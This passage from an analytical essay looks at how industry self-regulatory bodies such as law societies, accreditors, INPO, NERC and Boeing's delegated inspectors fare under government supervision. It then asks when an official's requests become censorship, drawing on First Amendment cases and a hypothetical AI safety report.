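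The Law Society appealed, but the legislature may repeal the Act before the court rules. The province's Conservatives won a majority in October 2026 after promising a repeal. *BC Conservatives’ promise to repeal Legal Professions Act* (Mach, 2026) quotes their leader, Lorne Doerkson, who had written to the legal organisations that government "should not be tinkering" with an independent bar and judiciary. His cabinet took office on 20 November, but a repeal has to wait because the legislature would not sit that autumn, as *No Fall Sitting for BC Legislature* (Fraser Valley News Network, 2026) reported. *CBABC invites dialogue with new BC government on Legal Professions Act* (So, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal has postponed its hearing until early 2027, as the parties wished, and that the Act is still not fully in force.

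The Law Society fought its own government in court and has kept its position, the clearest case of open defiance among these bodies. The present law still gives the attorney general a seat on its board. The current attorney general, Caroline Elliott, is not a lawyer (So 2026, *Caroline Elliott is BC's new attorney general*). If her government repeals the Act, the Law Society will have survived because of how people voted. As long as Skolrood's ruling stands, a later legislature could try again.

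### Lawyers in China

The All China Lawyers Association has many of the features that British Columbia's lawyers want to keep. Under China's Lawyers Law, it is a self-disciplinary organisation. Every lawyer must belong to it through a local association, delegates choose its leaders at a national congress, and it writes professional rules and disciplines members. Judged only by its charter, it might seem more autonomous than the SRA.

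The same law puts the Ministry of Justice and its local bureaus in charge of supervising and guiding the associations. The bureaus, not the associations, issue licences to practise, and they can fine lawyers, suspend them or revoke their licences. In October 2017 the Communist Party also set up a committee for the whole legal profession, with a vice-minister of justice as its secretary, so a leader of the Association who opposed the Ministry would also be opposing the Party.

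In August 2008, 35 Beijing lawyers published an appeal for direct elections to the city's lawyers' association, whose leaders they thought did not represent them. The association replied within days that campaigning in this way was illegal. The following March the authorities closed Yitong, a law firm where several of the campaigners worked, for six months, officially for letting an unlicensed person practise. Some of the campaigners then had trouble renewing their licences. The timing makes retaliation a much more likely explanation than the official reasons, though those may have been genuine in some cases.

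The Beijing association sided with the authorities against members who wanted to choose its leaders. This is much stronger evidence of government control than the Ministry's legal powers alone, since Quebec's cabinet also has strong powers over lawyers' rules. It also shows why the test of independence should be whether members can nominate and elect someone the supervisor dislikes, and whether that person and the voters keep their licences afterwards, not just whether elections exist.

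The professions' own failures don't explain this arrangement. China abolished its legal profession in the late 1950s, and when the state rebuilt it after 1979, lawyers at first worked as state employees. The Association, founded in 1986, had no earlier period of independence.

### College accreditors in the United States

American colleges can receive federal money, including their students' grants and loans, only if a federally recognised accreditor has approved them (Agarwal, *President Trump Signs New Executive Orders on Accreditation, Foreign Gifts*). Accreditors are private, and colleges supply most of their money and many of the people who run them. Congress tried to protect accreditors' judgement by barring the education secretary from writing regulations on the content of their quality standards. But the secretary decides which accreditors to recognise, and a college whose accreditor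 loses recognition must find another or lose its federal money.

Accreditors have sometimes deserved to lose federal recognition. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools kept approving Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain that collapsed in 2015 after regulators accused it of misleading students about job prospects. The Obama administration withdrew the accreditor's recognition in December 2016, the Trump administration restored it in 2018, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. The decision changed with each administration even though the evidence of bad accrediting was strong throughout.

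On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Reforming Accreditation To Strengthen Higher Education* (Federal Register, 2025). It accused accreditors of approving poor-quality colleges and of requiring unlawful discrimination through standards on diversity, equity and inclusion, and it singled out the accreditors of law and medical schools. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Reforms Accreditation to Strengthen Higher Education* (White House, 2025), lists the available sanctions as denial, monitoring, suspension or termination of recognition.

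Some accreditors had begun to give way before the order, as the main events of 2025 show.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February | The American Bar Association's council on legal education suspends its diversity standard for law schools |
| 28 February | The attorney general tells the council to repeal the standard or risk its recognition |
| March | The American Psychological Association's accreditors stop enforcing their diversity standard |
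| 23 April | The president signs the order |
| May | The law school council extends its suspension to August 2026, and the accreditor of medical schools drops its requirement for diversity programmes |
| 4 June | The Education Department tells Columbia University's accreditor that Columbia has broken civil rights law |
| 9 July | Federal agencies send a similar notice about Harvard to its accreditor |

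The threat to recognition was enough, so no official had to amend a standard, which Congress had made difficult anyway. The law schools' council first suspended its standard a week before the attorney general's letter. That looks like anticipatory compliance, but it isn't the whole explanation. The council had been rewriting the standard since the Supreme Court restricted race-conscious admissions in 2023, and several states had passed laws against diversity programmes, so it would probably have changed the wording even under a friendlier administration. The speed of the suspension is harder to explain without federal pressure.

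Commentators disagree about whether the accreditors' conduct justified the intervention. The AFT, a teachers' union, objects in its *accreditation executive order summary* that the order names no college that lost accreditation, or received any sanction, under the diversity standards. That is a fair criticism of the order's evidence, but a college may change its admissions to avoid a sanction, just as a private regulator may change a rule to avoid a veto. Gail Heriot, a law professor and critic of such standards, argued in 2008 that the law school accreditor had pressed George Mason University for years to admit more minority students. If an accreditor did push a college to discriminate unlawfully, the government had good reason to stop it. Threatening an accreditor's recognition over standards that are lawful but politically unwelcome would be much harder to defend.

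The notices about Columbia and Harvard went further, because they concerned particular universities already in dispute with the administration. Columbia's accreditor, the Middle States Commission on Higher Education, warned the university within a month that its accreditation might be in jeopardy. The New England Commission of Higher Education, which accredits Harvard, replied that it would follow its own procedures, which can give a college up to four years to correct problems. Both accreditors' existing rules required them to take a federal finding seriously, so the Columbia warning alone doesn't prove that the department dictated it. The New England commission's reply shows that an accreditor could still insist on its own timetable.

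The administration has also made the established accreditors easier to replace. In May 2025 the Education Department made it simpler for colleges to switch accreditors and began considering new ones again. The next month six southern public university systems announced they would form their own. Competition may well discipline a lazy accreditor, but a new one needs federal recognition before its approval can give colleges access to federal funds. Its founders therefore have a strong incentive to write standards the current administration will like.

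## Do industry safety bodies work better with a regulator behind them?

Evidence from chemicals, nuclear power and electricity suggests that industry bodies enforce more when a regulator is ready to step in, though the industries differ in other ways too. The regulator doesn't have to supervise the body itself. In nuclear power it has authority only over the plants, and that seems to have been enough to make operators take the private body's criticism seriously. Threatening a body's official recognition can make a lax one do its job, but it can also lead a body to drop standards, as some American college accreditors did.

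### A model of a body under threat

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory body that polices fraud. Agents invest money for customers, who can't see how well the investments turned out, so an agent can falsely report a poor result and keep the difference. Customers can keep agents honest by paying them a fee for reporting a good result, or through investigations that punish liars. The more frequent the investigations, the smaller the fee has to be.

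The body decides how often to investigate, and it aims to make its members as well off as possible. Without government oversight, it investigates less than customers would like, so customers have to pay large fees. It still investigates sometimes, because otherwise too many customers would take their money elsewhere. Controlling enforcement therefore gives members market power, even though they otherwise compete with one another.

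The government sees what the body has chosen and can add its own investigations. It cares about customers, but its investigations cost more because it knows less about the business. DeMarzo and colleagues found that the threat of government investigations makes the body investigate just enough to prevent them.

An example with invented numbers shows why. An investment returns $100 or $200 with equal probability. An agent who reports $100 when the true figure is $200 can hide $100, but loses it if someone investigates. An investigation costs customers $20 if the body does it and $60 if the government does. Agents dislike risk, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of their income. If someone investigates a share *p* of low reports, paying agents a fee of 100 × (1 − *p*)² dollars keeps them honest.

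Suppose the body would investigate 20% of low reports if left alone. The government would want 70% investigated, because beyond that point its extra investigations would cost customers more than they saved them in fees.

| Who investigates? | Share of low reports investigated | Fee for a good result | Customer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body, with no threat | 20% | $64 | $34.00 |
| The body does 20%, the government adds 50% | 70% | $9 | $21.50 |
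| The body does it all, to keep the government out | 70% | $9 | $11.50 |

Once the government is ready to act, members can't get more than $9 whatever the body does. But customers pay less if the body does all the investigating, so more of them stay. The body therefore raises its own investigation rate to 70%, and the government never has to investigate anyone.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, tested this in a Prague laboratory with 168 participants. In each pair, one person played the self-regulatory body and moved first, and the other played the government. Both could see the payoffs from every combination of choices. Fewer than half of the pairs reached the predicted outcome at first, and 50% to 60% did in the last few of the ten rounds. Pairs choosing at random would have reached it 11% of the time.

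The experiment supported the model a little less strongly than Van Koten and Ortmann concluded. People playing the government nearly always responded sensibly, but many of those playing the body failed to foresee the response. They had little reason to learn, because in the main version a body that enforced too little and provoked the government earned 10 units, while one that kept the government out earned 11. The experiment also assumed that customers and agents behave as the theory predicts, so it tested only part of the theory.

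The model also assumes that the government can see how much the body actually investigates. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, considered a body that can announce strict enforcement and then not carry it out. In that case the good result no longer holds, and the body leaves all the investigating to the government. He suggested that the government could restore the good result with fairly light supervision, only checking that the body does what it has announced and penalising it if it doesn't.

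### Chemical companies without sanctions

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without a regulator behind it. The industry's reputation had collapsed in the 1980s, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 its trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade. Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could punish one another.

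In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of the same size in the same line of business.

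Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong to the programme, but so were firms that polluted more than their peers. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, a test that depends heavily on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safer conclusion is that membership brought no measurable improvement, not that it made companies worse.

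Members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry also fell by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme helped by directing public attention to companies outside it. But later work supports the main finding. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001, corrected for the kinds of firm that chose to join, and also found no reduction in pollution relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

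The EPA regulated all these plants throughout, whether or not their owners belonged to Responsible Care. But nobody outside the industry could check whether members kept the programme's own promises and punish those that didn't. The industry eventually accepted part of this criticism. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the programme made independent certification compulsory in 2005.

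### Companies that promise to police themselves

A regulator's attention also affects whether individual companies keep such promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment or had often broken the law before.

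Threats from a regulator may not be enough to make self-regulation work, because a company that makes a promise to placate the regulator may lose interest once the regulator is satisfied. Regular inspection gives the company a continuing reason to keep its promise, since it has to expect someone to notice if it doesn't.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short also found that factories that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average, and that regulators then inspected them less. Both effects were strong among factories with clean records, but they found no evidence of either among factories with worse records. Regulators therefore seem to have reduced inspections at roughly the right factories. But if companies keep their promises because of heavy scrutiny, a regulator that rewards every promise with less scrutiny could undo the benefit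 of self-policing.

These studies cover factories that deal directly with a regulator, with no private body in between, so they are only indirect evidence about bodies like FINRA. They do suggest that the companies most in need of policing are the least reliable at policing themselves.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

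INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who spend roughly two weeks watching operators work, reading maintenance records and interviewing people. INPO discusses its findings privately with the plant's chief executive and gives the plant an unpublished rating from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO shows chief executives how their plants compare. At a yearly meeting in Atlanta, the head of a badly rated plant has to face colleagues whose own businesses depend on that plant's safety. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums, and it requires the plants it insures to belong to INPO. Responsible Care relied on embarrassment too, but its members didn't have experienced outsiders inspecting their factories or an insurer that charged them more for poor results.

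The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can fine an operator or close a plant. It doesn't appoint the board or approve the standards of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body, but NRC inspectors can read INPO's reports at the plants. King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

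The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, owned by Philadelphia Electric, shows what the regulator contributed. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO's president sent the company a scathing assessment of its senior managers, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO knew more about the company's management than the NRC did, but the company had been able to ignore INPO while the plant was running.

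The NRC sometimes chose not to regulate because INPO was already doing the work. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set requirements for training plant staff. The NRC decided in 1985 to rely largely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this did not meet Congress's demand for mandatory requirements, and the NRC issued a binding rule in 1993. The industry had avoided a government rule for eight years by running a programme the NRC accepted, much as the model predicts.

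Rees judged INPO highly successful, and reactors did become more reliable. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. But the NRC tightened its own rules over the same years, and companies had a strong financial reason to keep reactors running. The comparison with Responsible Care has similar problems. King and Lenox point out that there were fewer nuclear companies than chemical companies, and that they faced less competition because the government regulated their markets.

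Both bodies also missed a serious fault at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO's visits hadn't uncovered the damage, and the NRC had let the company put off the inspection that eventually led to its discovery. Having both a private and a government inspector adds less protection than it seems to if both rely on what the company tells them.

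### What the public could not read

INPO's system depends on confidentiality. Plant staff are more willing to describe their own mistakes if the account won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and other plants can then learn from those mistakes. But confidentiality also keeps information about nearby reactors from the public.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its reports on accidents and equipment failures, on condition that the NRC would not pass them on without INPO's consent. In 1984 Critical Mass Energy Project, a group connected with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, asked for copies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records but exempts confidential commercial information. The NRC refused, and the two sides fought in court for eight years.

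In August 1992 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. Under the older test, information was confidential if releasing it would harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The majority kept that test for documents companies must hand over, but adopted an easier one for documents they provide voluntarily, which the government could withhold if the company would not normally make them public.

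Critical Mass had warned that the new test would let agencies and companies keep information secret by agreeing to treat it as voluntarily submitted, even when the agency could have demanded it. The majority answered that the Act doesn't require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and wanted to keep the older test, which required courts to consider whether disclosure would do harm. The Supreme Court moved further from her position in 2019, when it rejected the requirement to show competitive harm in a case about food stamps.

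The majority's reasoning is sensible if the choice is between a candid confidential report and a bland public one. The NRC could have ordered plants to report the same events, but it could not easily have made their staff be frank. Still, a regulator that agrees to keep such reports confidential learns things about dangerous plants that it can't tell the people living near them. Those residents can read the NRC's own inspection reports, but not INPO's ratings.

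King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law made every factory publish its emissions. Outsiders cannot check in the same way whether plants that INPO rated badly went on to have more accidents, or whether INPO was gentler with its largest members. The evidence that INPO works is therefore harder for them to check than the evidence that Responsible Care did not.

### Electricity standards before and after FERC

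NERC operated without a supervisor for almost four decades, and its standards for the electricity grid were voluntary. On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint government task force found that FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had let trees grow into its power lines and had broken several of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to fine it. Congress created the present system in 2005, with FERC as supervisor, and from June 2007 a utility that broke a standard could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

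Supervision certainly made the standards enforceable. It is harder to show how many blackouts they have prevented, because very large blackouts are rare and the grid has changed in many other ways. NERC's record is better evidence of what happens when the supervisor wants a rule that the industry does not.

In April 2013 gunmen fired on an electricity substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The following February NERC's chief executive told senators he opposed a mandatory physical security standard because it would be inflexible and burdensome. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to write one, and NERC met the deadline. FERC approved the standard in November but told NERC to remove a word that might have let companies leave out important sites. It also dropped its proposal to let government authorities add sites to the list, which the industry had opposed, so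 the industry kept some control over how the standard worked.

The companies can resist the regulator by voting against standards it orders. NERC puts each draft standard to a ballot of utilities, generators, customers and others, and normally needs a two-thirds majority. In 2010 FERC objected that members could use this procedure to block a standard FERC had ordered. NERC then adopted a rule that, in such cases, lets its board require another ballot with a lower threshold and, if necessary, send FERC a standard that members have rejected.

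The board used this rule in August 2024. In October 2023 FERC had ordered new standards to stop solar farms, wind farms and batteries from switching themselves off during brief grid disturbances, as some had done. Members voted down drafts of one standard, partly because owners argued that some existing equipment could not comply. The board called a technical conference and another ballot, which needed 60% approval to pass. A revised version with exemptions for some older equipment passed easily in autumn 2024, and FERC approved it in July 2025.

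The exemptions make this a better example of supervision than a simple order would have been. The industry knew what the equipment could do, and NERC had to listen because of the ballots. Because FERC had set a deadline, the industry's objections could change the standard but not prevent one. An outsider still can't tell from the vote whether members were persuaded or had decided that FERC would get its way.

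FERC's powers have helped less when it has not used them. In February 2011, cold weather disabled power stations across Texas and neighbouring states, and millions of people lost electricity. FERC and NERC investigated together and recommended that generators prepare better for winter, and NERC then issued a voluntary guideline. In February 2021, a worse freeze cut off power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. NERC and FERC introduced mandatory standards for preparing generators for extreme cold only after this second freeze.

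FERC could have ordered a standard on its own authority after 2011. It knew about the problem and had helped write the report. NERC's industry members may have preferred the cheaper guideline, but FERC, as NERC's supervisor, accepted it.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

In aircraft certification, the regulator and the company work much more closely together. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner, but it lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing has worked under the current form of this arrangement since 2009. No other company takes part, so this isn't industry self-regulation, but it uses private expertise under government supervision for the same reasons, and the FAA's formal authority over the work is almost complete.

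Before the 737 MAX entered service, about 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, overseen by an FAA office of roughly 45 people. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single faulty sensor.

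A committee of the House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, and important FAA officials did not fully understand the change when they approved the aircraft and the training its pilots would need.

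The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The employees acted for the government, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. An experiment in India found a similar problem when factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors.

More government involvement would not necessarily have solved this. The committee found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. This capture of the agency gave employees who wanted to report a problem less reason to expect the FAA's support.

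In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, barred companies from interfering with them, and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. An expert panel required by the same law found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the work, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against people who raised concerns.

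Meanwhile, the FAA had taken back some work from Boeing's employees. From late 2019, its own inspectors issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In January 2024, one of the aircraft they had certified lost a panel in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had failed to refit four bolts. By the final inspection, the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts were missing, and Boeing had no record of the work that removed them. Final inspectors can easily miss a mistake like this, whether they work for the regulator or the company.

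In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years from 1 June. From 29 September it also let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which would let the agency compare their findings. This is a useful check on a private inspector, provided that Boeing doesn't treat aircraft more carefully during the FAA's weeks.

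### Why better performance does not prove autonomy

The body's enforcement in the invented example improved only because it could no longer decide how much to enforce. From outside, it would still look effective and independent, because the government never intervenes.

No agency directed Responsible Care, and it had no measurable effect on its members' pollution. INPO comes closer to combining independence with results, since it sets its own standards and the NRC can't rewrite them. But outsiders can't tell how often INPO has shaped its demands to what the NRC would accept, because the relevant reports and conversations are confidential.

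A regulator's powers also affect whether it can make an industry body stricter, more lenient, or both. In the model, the government can only add its own investigations, so the threat of them can make the body stricter but never more lenient. Similarly, the NRC can close a plant that INPO has approved, but it can't order INPO to give a bad plant a better rating. The SEC, by contrast, can make FINRA either stricter or more lenient, because it can veto FINRA's rules and reduce its penalties. So a government that can inspect and punish companies itself doesn't need power over an industry body's decisions to make that body work harder.

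## When does supervision become censorship?

Supervision becomes censorship when an official uses it to suppress or punish speech because of its content. This can be hard to recognise because agencies also have good reasons to keep some things secret. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026) argues that most opponents of "jawboning", the American term for informal government pressure on speech, can't tell it apart from ordinary government work. This confusion lets partisans excuse real pressure from their own side and call the other side's legitimate contacts censorship.

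### Separating secrecy from suppression

Suppose a private safety body tests an AI model and finds that the model can write a working attack on hospital software. The draft report includes the attack code and concludes that the developer's safeguards failed. A government official asks the body to withhold part of the report.

One test for censorship is whether the official would make the same request if the finding were politically convenient. Attack code is equally dangerous whether it embarrasses a favoured company or a foreign rival, so an official worried about attacks on hospitals would want it withheld in both cases. If the official would gladly publish the same code from a rival's model, they are probably objecting to the embarrassment.

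The request should also cover only the dangerous part. The body can usually delete the attack code and still publish that the safeguards failed and how often the attack worked. Removing the conclusion as well needs a separate reason, which occasionally exists. Naming vulnerable software before its maker has fixed it would tell attackers where to look, which justifies a delay until the fix is ready. A recipe for a dangerous pathogen may have to stay secret indefinitely, because nobody can issue a fix for it.

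An honest official should be willing to put the request in writing, with a reason and an end date, so that somebody else can review it.

| What the official asks for | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Delete the working attack code | Justified secrecy |
| Delay naming the software until its maker fixes it | Justified, if the delay is short and has an end date |
| Correct a failure rate that is wrong | Ordinary regulation |
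| Drop an accurate failure rate because it would embarrass a minister | Censorship |
| Publish the failures of foreign models but not domestic ones | Censorship, unless security explains the difference |

Officials can pass the first part of this test and still ask for too much. In March 1979 the American government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government was probably worried about the bomb, not the magazine's politics. But the author had worked largely from public sources, and the government dropped the case that September after others published similar information.

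### Pressure on a bookseller and an insurer

The First Amendment to the American constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through private companies. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). To protect young people's morals, Rhode Island had created a commission that could recommend prosecutions but couldn't punish anyone. The commission sent a book wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices listing "objectionable" publications, among them the novel *Peyton Place*. In the notices, it thanked Silverstein in advance for cooperating and mentioned that the police had the lists. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards. Silverstein stopped taking orders for the listed books and collected unsold copies from shops.

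The state called the notices advice, and Silverstein could lawfully have ignored them. The Court still ruled against the commission, eight to one, according to MTSU's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan*. The Court found that Silverstein had complied out of fear of prosecution. The state's lawyer admitted that several of the listed books were not legally obscene.

The publishers brought the case rather than Silverstein, the wholesaler. The Court let them sue partly because a wholesaler who has to stop selling a few titles has little reason to go to court. A private regulator under pressure from its supervisor is in a similar position, because it may lose little by dropping one finding and a good deal by suing the agency that approves its rules.

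In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a regulator with much more power, Maria Vullo, who oversaw New York's financial industry. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, offered its members insurance, some of which broke New York law by covering intentional crimes. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and told them she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed, and later that year it also paid a $5 million fine.

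The Court unanimously let the case go ahead. It had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true, because Vullo had asked for dismissal before trial. To bring such a claim, a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of official action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Judges consider the official's authority, the words used and how the recipient reacted, but no single factor decides the case. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them.

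Some of the NRA's insurance was illegal, but that didn't protect Vullo. A supervisor with a sound case against a private body can still break the law by offering to drop the case in return for silence. Vullo was still free to criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes a line between convincing people and coercing them.

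The NRA still lost its claim against Vullo. In July 2025 a federal appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law made clear that their conduct was illegal. Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator* explains that earlier cases had concerned pressure on businesses that publish or distribute speech, which insurers don't do. On 23 February 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's second appeal, as SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records. The 2024 ruling may make it harder for future officials to claim immunity.

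### Why the social media plaintiffs lost

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs lost at the Supreme Court because they couldn't show that government pressure had caused the restrictions on their posts, or was likely to cause new ones. Two states and five individuals had sued dozens of federal officials who had urged social media platforms to act against false claims about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake needed to bring a case, so it didn't decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

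The plaintiffs had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed a plaintiff's posts on that topic. But the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts, and had started restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the government communications at issue. Jill Hines, a health care activist, had the strongest evidence, yet Facebook had begun to target her posts before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

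The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, so proof of past harm was not enough. The officials' contacts with the platforms had fallen considerably by 2022, when Hines sued. The NRA had an easier task because it wanted damages for something that had already happened, and judges had to accept its account at that stage of the case.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, writing that the evidence about Hines was "more than sufficient" and that the ruling left future officials an attractive model (ABA Journal, *5th Circuit 'glossed over complexities,' Supreme Court says*). Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, worried that in practice nobody could challenge such pressure unless the platforms sued. The majority was right that officials can't have caused decisions made before they got involved. But its approach favours officials who press a company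 to do something it already half wants to do, which is also the easiest kind of pressure to apply.

### When officials take the credit

In April 2026, a federal judge in Illinois found much stronger causal evidence in *Rosado v. Bondi*. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group, and the company Kreisau Group ran an app, Eyes Up, where people posted videos and information about federal immigration agents' activities. In October 2025, Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app.

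The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment in Getting Apple and Google to Block* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Both companies had reviewed and accepted the content. Facebook had removed only five of many thousands of posts and comments, and had told Rosado that they didn't count against her group. The companies reversed their decisions immediately after officials contacted them. Attorney General Pamela Bondi then publicly took credit, saying her department had contacted Apple "demanding" the removal of a similar app.

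Judge Jorge Alonso concluded that the government had probably violated the First Amendment. By November 2026 the government had settled the lawsuit over Eyes Up, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). Most officials who pressure a private company give plaintiffs less evidence than Bondi did. If she had made the same demand by telephone and said nothing afterwards, Rosado would have had the timing and the earlier reviews as evidence, but no admission.

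The *Murthy* litigation ended in a settlement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration Agrees to Consent Decree in Missouri v. Biden* (2026) quotes terms under which the surgeon general and two federal agencies may not threaten five named platforms with punishment for leaving protected speech up, or direct or veto the platforms' decisions. They may still give the platforms information and say that posts are wrong. The terms were to last ten years once a judge approved them.

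This is a sensible line for any supervisor to follow, but the decree binds only a few officials. Sullum (2026) objected in *A Lawsuit Settlement Highlights Trump's Hypocrisy on Government Meddling With Social Media* that the same administration was pressing platforms to carry speech they would rather reject. Officials can also punish speech in the name of fighting censorship. According to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*, a judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy against censorship because it had probably targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation.

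### What a private body can do that an agency can't

The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private body can usually punish speech that an agency would have to tolerate. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private non-profit running New York's public television channels was not bound by the First Amendment, even though the city had chosen it and the state regulated it. Two producers therefore lost their free-speech claim against the non-profit, which had suspended them after they made a film criticising it.

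Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), government is responsible for a private decision if it coerces the decision or encourages it strongly enough, but not if it merely approves of it. Someone punished by a private safety body at an agency's request would therefore have to prove the agency's role. They would face the same problem that defeated the *Murthy* plaintiffs, because the body will often have its own reason to act, such as protecting its members' reputation.

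The gap is smaller for formal rules. In *Blount v. SEC* (1995), a federal appeals court treated a private body's rule restricting political donations by people who sell municipal bonds as government action, because the SEC had approved the rule and the industry had to obey it. The court then upheld the rule as a justified measure against corruption, and it upheld a similar FINRA rule in 2019. So even if FINRA itself is private, its members can challenge an SEC-approved rule that limits their speech. This argument is not available against a decision to shelve a report or quietly warn an employee, because the SEC does not approve such decisions.

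Private status also gives an independent body its own right to publish, and officials violate that right if they coerce it into silence.

### Film and comic-book codes

Film studios adopted rules for themselves when the government could still censor them directly. In 1915 the Supreme Court ruled that films were a business and not part of the press. Several states had censorship boards, and legislators introduced bills to create more. The studios formed an association in 1922 under Will Hays, a former postmaster general, and in 1930 adopted the Production Code. They enforced it loosely until 1934, when Catholic groups organised a boycott and Congress was considering federal regulation. The association then set up an office under Joseph Breen, and members agreed to pay $25,000 if they released a film without the office's certificate.

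Besides restricting sex and violence, the Code barred films from ridiculing the law, creating sympathy for breaking it, or depicting relationships between black and white people. Political films also faced objections. In 1936 MGM abandoned a film of Sinclair Lewis's novel *It Can't Happen Here*, about fascism in America, after Breen had demanded many changes. Lewis blamed Hays for the decision, but MGM said the reason was cost.

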